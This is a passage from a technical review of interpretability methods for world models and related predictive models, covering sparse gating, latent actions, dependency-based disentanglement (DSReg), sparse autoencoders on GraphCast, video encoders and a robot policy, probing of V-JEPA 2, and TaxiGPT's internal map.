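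### Gates that leave most of the memory unchanged

In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022) designed the recurrent memory of a Dreamer-style world model so that only a few parts of it change at each step. They argue that many factors stay constant for long periods, since objects may lie still until a force acts on them. An agent that sees only part of a scene also has to remember objects that are out of view.

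At each step, the memory in these models moves every entry some of the way from its old value to a proposed new one. For entry $i$,

$$m_i^{\text{new}}=m_i^{\text{old}}+u_i\,\big(p_i-m_i^{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the proposed value and $u_i$ is the entry's gate. In an ordinary recurrent network of this type, the gates lie between 0 and 1, so old values fade gradually. With a gate of 0.05, only 8% of the original value remains after 50 steps. Variational Sparse Gating makes every gate exactly 0 or 1, so the model either copies an entry unchanged or replaces it. A network computes the probability that each gate opens, and the program draws the gates at random using these probabilities. Training penalises probabilities that differ from a fixed value, which the designer chooses to control how many entries change.

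In the BringBackShapes environment, an agent pushes objects to a goal area while seeing only the region around itself. The method beat DreamerV2 there at most combinations of arena size and number of distracting objects. On existing benchmarks, it helped when the viewpoint changed or rewards were rare.

These results concern memory and robustness, the benefits the paper claims in its introduction. They do not show that people can interpret the gates, though the gates do provide a readable record of which memory entries the model rewrote in each frame. A researcher could compare this record with the simulator's and check whether a particular gate opens when a particular object moves. An entry that mixes several factors would fail this test, because its gate would have to open whenever any of them changed. Some gates would also open by chance. The memory itself remains dense, since nothing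 in the method pushes its entries towards zero.

### Sparse codes for actions

A model can also use a separate code for the change between two frames. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) learned such codes from online videos, which have no action labels. During training, one network summarises the difference between the current frame and the next in 128 numbers, called a latent action. The world model then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the latent action.

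If nothing limited the latent action, it could contain the entire next frame. The team compared three ways of limiting it.

- The sparse version penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Additional terms keep the code from shrinking to zero and make each entry vary across the dataset. As in Sparse-TD-JEPA, the penalty concentrates the code in fewer entries but does not force the others to be exactly zero.
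- The noisy version adds random noise to the code and pushes its distribution towards a standard Gaussian, which makes it dense.
- The quantised version chooses the code from a learned codebook, with up to 32,768 entries in the largest setting.

Relaxing the constraint steadily improved the predictions of the sparse and noisy versions, while the quantised version performed about the same as a model with no latent action. In one video where a man walks into the scene, the sparse and noisy versions reproduced him, but the quantised version showed something closer to a blob. The noisy codes are dense, so the advantage seems to come from using continuous codes rather than from sparsity.

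The team also tested whether a latent action has the same effect in different videos. When they applied the latent actions from a video of a man walking to the left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and began moving left. To measure this, they applied the latent actions from one video to a second, inferred the actions again from the predicted video, and applied those to the first. The table shows the results for the least constrained version of each code. The errors measure how different the predicted frames look from the real ones in videos of human activities. The last column gives the difference between the planned and the recorded movement of a real robot arm.

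| Latent action | Error, original | Error after transfer | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.13 m |
| Noisy | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.10 m |
| Quantised | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 m |

A comparable model trained with the robot's real actions had a planning error of 0.15 m. In a separate test, prediction error at least doubled at artificial scene cuts, which ruled out that the latent actions simply copy the next frame.

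These experiments are interventions, so they provide causal evidence that a latent action transfers a movement from one scene to another. But they use all 128 numbers of the latent action together to measure prediction, leakage, transfer and planning. None of them tests whether a single number represents something like "move left".

In *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adopted the same sparsity penalty and wrote that it leads to "more compact and interpretable latent representations", but they did not test whether the representations were more interpretable. Their experiments measure only how well a probe recovers the robot's physical actions, how well the model reconstructs the next frame, and how often the robot succeeds. The probes may use every entry, so they can't show that individual entries are meaningful. The paper also does not report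 how sparse the codes became.

The kind of code also mattered less on robot tasks than for online videos. On the LIBERO benchmark, the average success rate was 91.5% with sparse latent actions, 91.3% with unconstrained ones and 91.0% with quantised ones. Quantised latent actions did best when the robot started from unfamiliar positions, at 51.7% compared with 46.8% for sparse ones. They did slightly worse than the others on two-armed tasks. Garrido and colleagues likewise found that quantised codes were adequate for simple robot movements. Quantised codes may therefore be weak only in varied scenes where many kinds of change can occur.

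### Mechanism sparsity

The dependencies between one time step and the next can also be sparse. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) proposes favoring codes in which each entry's next value depends on few of the current entries and actions.

Suppose the cube is out of reach and a command $a$ moves the gripper:

$$c'=c,\qquad g'=g+a.$$

There are three dependencies here, because each position depends on its own previous value and the gripper's also depends on the command. In the mixed code, with $u=(c+g)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(c-g)/\sqrt2$, the same movement becomes

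$$u'=u+\frac{a}{\sqrt2},\qquad v'=v-\frac{a}{\sqrt2}.$$

The command now affects both entries, which makes four dependencies. A penalty on the number of dependencies therefore favours the separate code, even though every entry may be nonzero in every frame. Without the command, both codes would have two dependencies and the same penalty.

According to Zheng and colleagues, this method ties the code to the observations through a decoder or an explicit probability model of the observations. A JEPA such as LeWM has neither.

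Contact causes another difficulty, because the cube's next position also depends on the gripper while the gripper is pushing it. A fixed list of dependencies has to include every one that ever occurs, so the list for a long recording of many objects may include almost every possible dependency.

### Which objects affect which

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) avoids this by letting the list change between time steps. For example, two billiard balls that are far apart have no connection until they are about to collide.

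SPARTAN is a transformer that represents each object as a token and predicts all the objects' next states. In an ordinary transformer, each token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights don't reliably show which objects influence which, because information with a small weight may be essential and information with a large weight may have no effect on the prediction. SPARTAN adds an on-off switch to every connection between tokens.

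1. For each pair of objects, the model uses their current states to compute the probability that information may pass from one to the other.
2. It draws a 0 or a 1 with this probability. A 0 blocks the connection completely.
3. It repeats this in every layer and counts the paths from each object to each other object.
4. Training minimises the average number of paths, provided that the prediction error stays as low as that of a model with every connection open.

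The third step is necessary because influence can pass through an intermediate object. If the gripper influences the first cube in one layer and the first cube influences a second cube in the next, the gripper also influences the second cube. With $A^l$ as the table of open connections in layer $l$, and $\mathbb I$ as the identity matrix, which represents each object keeping its own information, the product

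$$\bar A=(A^{L}+\mathbb I)\cdots(A^{2}+\mathbb I)(A^{1}+\mathbb I)$$

gives the number of paths for every pair of objects.

The table shows the average number of connections one would have to add or remove to turn the learned graph into the reference graph. The simulators provide the true graphs for Interventional Pong, a version of the video game, and CREATE, a two-dimensional physics environment. For real traffic recordings, the reference is a set of human labels, which Lei and colleagues describe as subjective.

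| Environment | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

This is a fairer comparison than most in the field. The ordinary transformer predicts almost as well as SPARTAN in the simulated environments and slightly better in traffic, so SPARTAN's more accurate graphs aren't a by-product of much better predictions. The team also turned the ordinary transformer's attention weights into a graph using the threshold that gave the best match with the reference, an advantage nobody would have in practice. An empty graph would have been a useful additional baseline, because a low error is easier to achieve when few objects interact.

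The team also removed objects that, according to the reference graph, should have had no influence, and measured how much the prediction errors changed. In CREATE, the errors changed by 138% for the ordinary transformer, 74% for the model with one fixed graph, and least for SPARTAN. This test shows that the learned connections affect the predictions in addition to matching the reference graph.

The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *SPARTAN* calls the result a "highly interpretable world model". The evidence supports this for the graph of interactions, but not for the latent code. In the two simulated environments, the researchers gave the model a mask for each object and encoded each object separately, so the model did not have to separate the ball from the paddle, which the rotation problem makes difficult. Each token is still dense and may mix position, speed and shape. The graph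 can show that the ball is influencing the paddle, but not whether the ball's position or speed is responsible. Lei and colleagues suggest training the encoder together with the sparse connections as future work.

### Dependency footprints

DSReg, the method of Zheng and colleagues, tries to unmix the code using how the image depends on it within a single frame, and needs no object masks. It starts with a code $h(z)=Qz$, where $z$ contains the true factors and $Q$ is an unknown rotation. LeJEPA's theorem guarantees such a code if its assumptions hold. DSReg then searches for a second rotation $R$ that undoes the mixing.

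The dependency footprint of a factor is the set of observed variables that it can affect. An observed variable might be a pixel or the average colour of a small patch. Suppose there are three of them:

$$x_1=c,\qquad x_2=c+\tfrac12g^2,\qquad x_3=g.$$

The cube's footprint is {1, 2} and the gripper's is {2, 3}. The table gives the rate at which each observed variable changes with each entry of the separate and mixed codes.

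| Observed variable | $c$ | $g$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | $g$ | $0.71(1+g)$ | $0.71(1-g)$ |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The separate code has four nonzero dependencies and the mixed one has six, because each mixed entry affects everything that either factor affects. If $c$ and $g$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are $u$ and $v$. The two codes then have the same distribution, so they are equally dense even though their dependencies differ.

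The theorem says that choosing the rotation with the fewest nonzero dependencies,

$$\min_R\left\|\frac{\partial x}{\partial(Rh)}\right\|_0,$$

recovers every factor, up to order and sign. Besides the rotated code, it has two requirements. No two factors may have the same footprint, a condition that Zheng and colleagues call Structural Diversity. The effects of different factors on an observed variable must also not cancel, meaning that no fixed weighted sum of them is zero for every state unless all the weights are zero.

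The proof starts with any code that contains mixed units. If effects cannot cancel, a mixed unit's footprint is the union of the footprints of all the factors it contains. Because a rotation is invertible, each mixed unit can be assigned a different one of the factors it contains. Replacing each mixed unit with its assigned factor never enlarges a footprint. At least one of the factors has a footprint that contains none of the others' footprints. The mixed unit assigned to this factor also contains another factor, which adds at least one observed variable to the unit's footprint. Replacing that unit therefore reduces the total, so a code with mixed units can't have the fewest dependencies.

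Structural Diversity allows footprints to overlap heavily or even lie inside one another. For example, the lighting may affect every pixel, while a small lamp on the robot affects only a few. Earlier theorems based on sparse dependencies excluded such nested footprints. Structural Diversity also permits tables with few zeros, as long as the footprints differ.

Cancellation can make the criterion fail. If there were only two observed variables, $x_1=c$ and $x_2=c+g$, the separate code would have three dependencies. The mixed code would also have three, because $x_2=\sqrt2\,u$ doesn't depend on $v$. Zheng and colleagues found that such failures disappear quickly when the observations are not exactly linear. In synthetic worlds that blended linear and nonlinear functions, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which scores one-to-one matches between factors and units, passed 0.9 once the nonlinear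 part made up about 10% of the blend.

### Finding the rotation

In practice, nobody knows the true derivatives, and estimates of them are rarely exactly zero, so DSReg replaces the count with the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values.

1. Train the encoder with LeJEPA, rescale its code so that all entries are uncorrelated and have variance one, and freeze it.
2. Choose a set of example codes, called anchors, and find each anchor's nearest neighbours among the other codes.
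3. For each anchor $a$, fit a linear regression that predicts the observed variables from the neighbours' codes. Its coefficients form a table $B_a$ of estimated derivatives.
4. Find the rotation that minimises the average L1 norm of the rotated tables:

$$\mathcal L(R)=\frac1m\sum_{a=1}^{m}\left\|B_aR^{\top}\right\|_1,$$

where $m$ is the number of anchors.

In the example with three observed variables, the average L1 norm of the true derivatives is 3.80 for the separate code and 4.48 for the mixed one. But the L1 norm depends on the size of the dependencies as well as their number, so minimizing it does not always give the same rotation as minimizing the number alone. In some of the synthetic worlds that Zheng and colleagues generated, the norm was lower for a slightly mixed code than for the separate one.

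The method trains no decoder, but its regressions use the observed variables. Each regression needs more neighbours than the code has entries, and the paper recommends 1.5 times as many, which would be 288 for a code as long as LeWM's. The method can handle much longer codes, and ran on codes with up to 8,192 entries on one graphics processor. The MCC fell only slightly as the codes grew, from 0.85 with 128 entries to 0.82 with 2,048.

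After the final rotation, every entry still has a Gaussian distribution, so the active fraction remains 1.0. DSReg can give the gripper's height its own entry, with a different value in every frame.

### Recovering the factors one by one

Zheng and colleagues compared DSReg with three standard ways of choosing a rotation. Principal component analysis (PCA) searches for the directions of greatest variance, Varimax for entries with a few large values, and FastICA for directions in which the distribution is least Gaussian. For this test, they mixed known Gaussian factors with a random rotation and gave DSReg the exact derivatives.

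| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
| No further rotation | 0.65 |
| PCA | 0.62 |
| Varimax | 0.64 |
| FastICA | 0.64 |
| DSReg | 0.90 |

A linear probe had an $R^2$ of 1 in every case. PCA, Varimax and FastICA use only the distribution of the codes, which a rotation of Gaussian factors leaves unchanged, so they cannot identify the original axes. All the methods start with the same code and cannot add information to it, so the comparison isolates the choice of axes.

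The next experiments used encoders trained on two sets of images, each with eight independent factors. In the first set, each factor controls the intensity of a different coloured part. In the second, each factor moves one object along its own lane. DSReg raised the MCC from 0.63 to 0.96 on the first set and from 0.59 to 0.96 on the second. This nearly matched a supervised oracle that used the true factor values to choose the best rotation, so almost all the remaining error came from the encoder. After the rotation, a few labelled examples were enough to find the entry for a factor and read off the factor's value with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, compared with less than zero before the rotation.

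DSReg also worked on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes that other researchers had designed, where it raised the MCC from 0.64 to 0.92. Another sparsity criterion, applied to the same estimated derivatives, reached only 0.76, so the benefit of sparse dependencies depends on the criterion. On dSprites, a set of simple moving shapes, DSReg reached an MCC of only about 0.60. A linear probe's $R^2$ was also low, at about 0.53, so the encoder had not met the theorem's starting condition, and a rotation cannot restore missing information or undo a nonlinear distortion.

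Zheng and colleagues also tested whether their method fails where their theorem predicts. In synthetic worlds with distinct footprints, the method recovered the factors almost perfectly, even when some footprints lay inside others or differed in only one observed variable. When two factors had identical footprints, it found the plane containing them but not each factor's direction within it. This strongly supports the theory, because the method failed exactly where the dependencies contain no information about those directions.

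### Using a few entries at a time

The team then tested whether the separated entries are useful for six tasks in which a program could use only a few entries at a time. The tasks took place in three simulated environments: navigation between two rooms, the block-pushing task PushT, and a robot arm that slides a puck. The team used a random rotation to mix the true state of each environment, then compared results before and after applying DSReg.

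Three of the tasks involved visual editing. Given a start image and a goal image, the program usually changed only the entry that differed most between their codes, then looked up the recorded image with the closest code. An edit succeeded if the intended factor reached its goal and the others stayed nearly the same.

The other three covered control, prediction and monitoring. For each, the program fitted a small linear world model to 64 recorded transitions and let each entry's change depend on only one or two inputs. The control program used this model to rank sequences of recorded actions, then carried out the best one in the simulator. The prediction program ran the model forward for five steps. The monitoring program had to detect transitions in which the researchers had replaced one factor of the next state with an implausible value.

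DSReg improved all six results and won in nearly every run. The team repeated the last three tasks with encoders trained on images.

| Task | Measure | Before DSReg | After DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Prediction | $R^2$ after five steps | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Monitoring | Detection score (1 is perfect) | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The gains are smaller than one might expect from the rise in MCC, and monitoring was almost perfect even with the mixed code. The limit on the number of inputs also matters, because a linear model that could use every entry could undo the rotation by itself. Ordinary retrieval with the whole code was no better after DSReg. The results show that simple programs can do more with a few separated entries than with a few mixed ones, but they don't show that a planner like LeWM's would choose better actions.

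### Limits of DSReg

Like LeJEPA, the theorem assumes that the world consists of independent Gaussian factors. DSReg's rotation still improved the MCC under some departures from this assumption, when the training images contained correlated factors or rare values. But DSReg can only rotate the code the encoder provides, and encoders trained on an agent's recorded behaviour may distort the state, as Klindt and colleagues found with their simulated arm. If the code has more entries than the world has factors, DSReg also has to select a smaller set of directions first. In the experiments that tested this, the researchers set the number to keep.

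All the experiments used simulated or rendered data, and Zheng and colleagues call the lack of tests on a physical robot the clearest limitation. They discuss the sparse codes of Rectified LpJEPA as a complementary approach but do not measure how well those codes match individual factors, so it is unknown whether sparse dependencies or sparse activations would better separate the factors in the cube task.

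Camera images may also violate Structural Diversity more often than the paper suggests. A factor's footprint includes every pixel it can affect in any state. If a cube can be anywhere on a table, its left–right and forward–backward positions can affect the same pixels, and so can the position of a gripper that moves over the same area. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that DSReg will separate these factors. The image sets with the best results didn't have this problem, because each factor had its own part of the image or its own lane.

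The practical method may still succeed in such cases because it uses the dependencies around each anchor instead of combining them over all states. When a cube is in a given place, moving it sideways mainly changes the pixels along its left and right edges, while moving it forwards changes those along its front and back. Averaging the L1 norm over many anchors can preserve this difference even if the complete footprints are identical. The improvement in PushT, where the agent and the block move around the same area, suggests that the method can use such local differences, but the theorem does not cover them.

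## Reading world models after training

Building sparsity into a world model takes extra tuning and can reduce accuracy. For interpretability, it is worth doing only if the resulting model is easier to understand than an ordinary one analyzed with good tools after training. Several teams have applied such tools to predictive models that weren't trained to be sparse. Most of these models take no actions, so they are world models only in a broad sense, but the results are a baseline that a built-in sparse code has to improve on.

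### A cyclone latent in GraphCast

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, each with a dense vector of 512 numbers that 16 layers update in turn. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a top-K sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors from the eighth layer. The SAE had 4,096 latents, up to 32 of which could be active at each point.

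Many latents followed the time of day or the season. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not an input to GraphCast, but MacMillan and Ouellette stress that this is only a correlation. As a control, they trained another SAE on a GraphCast with random weights. This SAE's latents also followed daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data contain them, but the most active ones mainly corresponded to regions of the globe. In the trained model, some latents followed the layout of the mesh instead of the weather.

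The team then looked for tropical cyclones, using hand-labeled maps of storms from 2019 to 2021. They fitted a separate detector to each latent and to each of the 512 original entries, and scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cyclone points found. The best latent scored 0.48 and the best original entry scored 0.01.

The original entries are more informative than that gap suggests. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a detector that found every cyclone point but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would score 0.02. A sparse latent avoids most false alarms because it is exactly zero almost everywhere. There were also eight times as many SAE latents to choose from as original entries. A linear probe on all 512 entries would have been a stronger baseline.

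MacMillan and Ouellette also changed the cyclone latent, multiplying it by a constant at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that only the latent differed. Raising the latent strengthened the predicted winds and lowered the pressure, while reducing it weakened the storm. The hurricane kept roughly its usual path and faded over land, except when they raised the latent by 50%, which produced an unphysical runaway storm. For moderate changes, the wind around the eye still matched the pressure gradient, as the physics of a real cyclone requires. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

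This is good causal evidence, because the effect appears in a forecast that a meteorologist can check. But the team repeated the change at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single change would last through later predictions. They also didn't try steering with a dense direction, such as the average difference between vectors inside and outside cyclones. That might have worked as well, in which case the SAE would have helped to find the concept but wouldn't have been needed to control it.

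### Flickering latents in video encoders

In video, unlike in still images, a useful label has to stay attached to an object as it moves. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 latents, 64 of them active, on the encoders DINOv2 and VideoMAE. DINOv2 processes each frame as a separate image, while VideoMAE learned from video by reconstructing hidden patches. Most of the clips showed people handling objects.

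An ordinary SAE encodes every patch of every frame separately. A small change between frames can alter which 64 latents score highest, so a latent for a pushing hand may switch off for a frame and then come back. Dokme and Vishwanath measured the correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames. The average fell 36%, from 0.435 for DINOv2's original entries to 0.277 for the SAE's latents, so sparse coding had made the representation harder to follow over time.

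Averaging the latents over time afterwards barely raised the correlation, and the accuracy of a classifier that identified the action from the latents fell from 19.1% to about 7%. Adding a training term that rewards similar codes for the same patch position in consecutive frames worked better. Together with a nested dictionary, this term raised the correlation to 0.462, but the SAE then explained 28% of the variance instead of 45%. Kuang and colleagues' temporal Jaccard loss has a similar purpose in LpWM, where the predictor itself has to use the steadier code.

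Dokme and Vishwanath also found a flaw in the similarity score that Pach and colleagues introduced for images. When they measured similarity using the same encoder the latents came from, VideoMAE's latents scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's scored between 0.32 and 0.37. When they used CLIP for both, all the scores were about 0.68. VideoMAE's apparent advantage came largely from using its own encoder to measure similarity.

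In a control test, the classifier reached 19.6% accuracy with an SAE whose decoder kept its random starting directions, compared with 19.7% with a fully trained SAE. The trained decoder reconstructed the activations far better, however. Classification accuracy therefore can't show that the SAE has found meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues found much the same for language models.

In an SAE trained on DINOv2's activations to be consistent over time, the team zeroed the ten latents that the classifier relied on most. This cut the classifier's accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random latents had no effect. The classifier was a separate model trained on the SAE's output, so the experiment shows which latents the classifier used, but not which ones matter to DINOv2's own computation. The study did not test what the latents do in either encoder.

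### Signs of failure in a robot policy

OpenVLA is a robot policy, a model that chooses a robot's next movement from a camera image and an instruction. It does not predict the next state, but people would like to tell from its activations when it is about to fail. For *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts at ten simulated household tasks, about half of which succeeded. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents, 64 of them active, on activations from the first layer.

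They first tested how well the latents predicted an attempt's outcome, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the predictor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, with chance at 0.5. The latents scored 0.81 and the original dense activations 0.80, so the sparse code kept the relevant information but added little. The team also restarted the simulator from saved states to estimate when each failure became unavoidable. Before that point, the latents scored 0.71 and the dense activations 0.65, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

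Much of the predictor's score may come from identifying the task. The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. The ten tasks' success rates imply that a predictor given only the task would score about 0.70 over the 500 attempts. The actual predictor scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps of an attempt. Rogers and colleagues compared it with always guessing the more common outcome at each time step, but that comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

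The same problem affects individual latents. For each latent, the team looked at the 30 attempts in which it was most active. For three of the four latents most strongly linked to failure, all 30 were attempts at the moka-pot task and 29 failed, but 30 random attempts at that task would include 26 failures on average. Latent 480 is more convincing because its 30 attempts, 29 of which failed, came from four tasks. It tended to be active when the robot had nearly stopped moving beside the object it was meant to pick up.

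A vision-language model then wrote descriptions of what the robot was doing when each latent became active. A second test used these descriptions to predict the latents' activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other latents. The descriptions varied a lot in quality, and one predicted worse than chance. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

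They described the latents but did not change any to see whether the robot would behave differently. They cite other work on robot policies that did, including a study by Swann and colleagues in which some individual SAE latents steered the robot's behaviour.

### Eight codes for V-JEPA 2

*Probing the Latent World* tries to make a trained V-JEPA 2 model readable with a discrete code instead of an SAE. V-JEPA 2 is a large video encoder that learned by predicting the latent codes of hidden patches. The encoder stays frozen, and a small added network compresses each of its patch vectors to 256 numbers, then replaces the result with the closest of eight codebook entries. The most common entry among a video's 1,568 patches becomes the label for the whole video.

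Only five of the eight codes were used, and one of them was the most common in all five action categories in the experiment. Nearly every archery video and about 90% of bowling videos received that code. Marching was the most distinctive category, with about 70% of its videos receiving the common code and the rest receiving one of two others.

The paper reports that these differences are highly significant, with $p$ about 0.0001 or lower. But the tests treat patches from one video as independent observations, and the paper acknowledges that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos, nine or ten per category. The difference between archery and bowling may therefore be due to a single video.

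The codes also carried little information about the action. The paper gives 0.036 to 0.117 bits, but calculating from its reported frequencies gives those values in nats, or about 0.05 to 0.17 bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Perfectly telling apart two equally common categories would take 1 bit. Even the little information the codes carried may be about the scenery rather than the action, since archery and bowling take place in different surroundings.

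The paper's "interventions" consist of choosing different videos. Nobody changed a code and measured the effect. The paper also suggests that the shared code reflects physical structure common to all the actions, but acknowledges a simpler possibility, that eight codes are too few to show the differences between them. Probes can recover much finer detail from the same encoder, which supports the simpler explanation.

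### How V-JEPA 2 stores the direction of motion

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and a large version of VideoMAE. Some probes had to detect videos of physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing. Their accuracy rose sharply about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, from near chance (50%) to between 85% and 95%. In simulated videos of a rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about the depth where probes began to detect impossible events.

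They then tested which computation produces this information. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between patches. In the layers where the information appears, some heads mainly combine patches that are close in space and time. Suppressing this local attention reduced the $R^2$ for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and the accuracy on impossible events from 78% to 62%, but accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is causal evidence about how the model works internally, and getting it did not require a sparse code.

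Single units were partly readable. Many hidden units responded most strongly to one direction of motion and less as the motion turned away from it, so a person could describe such a unit as "responds most to motion up and to the left". Together, their preferred directions covered the full circle, but no unit represented the direction of motion on its own, just as no unit in a place code represents a coordinate on its own.

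To find out how widely the model spreads this information, Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe for direction of motion, removed the probe's axis from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They could do this 40 to 50 times before the probes did no better than chance. Changing the activations along one probe's axis left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing them along all the probes' axes brought it within half a degree.

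Redundancy explains the difference. If 40 entries each hold a copy of a number and a probe averages them, changing one entry shifts the average by only a fortieth as much. An engineer who edited a single readable entry would conclude that it does nothing. The causal evidence is also limited because the team used probes to measure the effect of steering and did not check what V-JEPA 2 predicted afterward.

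LeWM's latent code should be less redundant in this way, because its bell-curve penalty pushes the entries to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a code met this target exactly, removing the direction a linear probe found for a factor would leave nothing about that factor for a second linear probe to read. That direction would still run across many entries, which is the rotation problem again. The hidden layers of LeWM's encoder and predictor have no such penalty and may be as redundant as V-JEPA 2's.

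### Steering with a concept vector

A probe's weights can also be used to change the model. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained linear probes to separate possible from impossible events in a small VideoMAE. The best probe, on the fifth layer after the initial one, was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a probe on the initial layer, so the model showed little sign of the sharp transition in V-JEPA 2.

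Alam then scaled the probe's weight vector to length one, multiplied it by $\alpha$, and added the result to every patch. With $\alpha=5$ the probe classified all the test videos as impossible, and with $\alpha=-5$ it classified them all as possible. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is directly steerable.

The measurement does not support that conclusion, because the same probe supplied the vector and judged the result. If $f$ is the average activation, $w$ the probe's weights and $b$ its constant, the probe's score after the change is

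$$w\cdot\Big(f+\alpha\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big)+b=(w\cdot f+b)+\alpha\|w\|.$$

The score must rise with $\alpha$ whatever the model does with the information. Any linear probe would pass this test, including one trained on random labels.

A second result has a similar flaw. Adding the vector in layers 0 to 5 changed the classifications, but adding it in layers 6 to 11 did not, which Alam takes as evidence that the relevant representation is in the earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, which changes to later layers can't affect. A proper test would measure a later output, such as the patches that VideoMAE's decoder reconstructs. Alam leaves this to future work.

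### TaxiGPT's overlapping map

Dense codes can also make a model fail, according to *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained transformers on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of turns, and the model had to predict the next turn. The map implied by the models' routes looked little like the real one, which has 4,580 intersections. This suggested that the models had not learned the map.

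In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the activations of one of these models, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors identified the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. The model also represented the streets, since a linear probe given its activations and a legal move found the next intersection 89% of the time.

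An intervention showed that the model uses these vectors. The team subtracted the vector for the taxi's true position and added the vector for a different intersection, one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and it chose it 8% of the time when the team used the vectors of random intersections instead. This dense model therefore had an accurate map and used it, and the researchers needed only labelled positions to find it.

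The failures came largely from how close together the model places its intersection vectors. Its activation vectors have 1,600 entries, but 90% of the variation among 4,516 intersection vectors lies in only 244 dimensions. The average angle between an intersection's vector and the nearest other intersection vector is 48 degrees. When the taxi is at one intersection, projecting the activations onto that nearest vector therefore gives about two-thirds of the true intersection's value. The one-third margin shrinks as the position signal weakens, until noise can give a wrong intersection the highest value.

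In Vafa and colleagues' test rides, the destination was typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. The position signal weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides. Beckmann and colleagues sorted most of these failures into four types, which differ in how weak the position signal is and how much noise accompanies it. In the type with the weakest signal, the signal was still about half as strong as in harmless mix-ups, but the leading wrong intersection overlapped little with the true one. Removing the activity that did not belong to the true intersection cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type. Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move reduced the share of rides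 with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%.

Training made the vectors overlap in a way that limits the resulting errors. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, so a model that confuses two of them will often still make a legal move. It can then recover its position from the intersections it recently passed.

TaxiGPT supports the worry about densely packed codes because its interventions link overlap between the vectors for different intersections to mistakes. In a one-hot code with an entry for every intersection, the vectors would be perpendicular, so a strong signal for one intersection would not partly activate another. Such a code suits intersections because the taxi is at only one at a time.

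But Beckmann and colleagues did not train a sparse version, and some of their results make it uncertain that one would do better. Two narrower models, with 384 entries instead of 1,600, made an illegal move on only about 3% of the test rides. One of them packed its intersections more tightly than TaxiGPT, into 183 dimensions with an average angle of 42 degrees, yet had the lowest failure rate of all the models. So overlap alone doesn't determine how often a model fails. How reliably the model activates the right intersection also matters, and the researchers suggest that this could improve with more training on situations where the taxi is still far from its destination after many moves. A sparse code with a weak position signal might still activate the wrong entry.

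### Latent rollout consistency

TaxiGPT had a readable map but did not always use it well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider looked for a similar gap in world models that take actions. They call a model faithful if predicting in the latent code gives the same result as letting the real environment change and then encoding it. Let $r(s)$ be the code for the environment's state $s$, $f$ the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the model's predictor. For every state and action, a faithful model satisfies

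$$\hat f(r(s),a)=r(f(s,a)).$$

Different states must also have different codes, since otherwise an encoder that gave everything the same code would qualify.

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model meets the first condition. The program encodes the start of a recorded episode and runs the predictor forward for $H$ steps with the recorded actions, without showing it any new observations. It then compares the predicted code $\hat z_H$ with the code $z_H$ that the encoder gives to what really happened:

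$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum\|z_H-\hat z_H\|^2}{\sum\|z_H-\bar z_H\|^2}.$$

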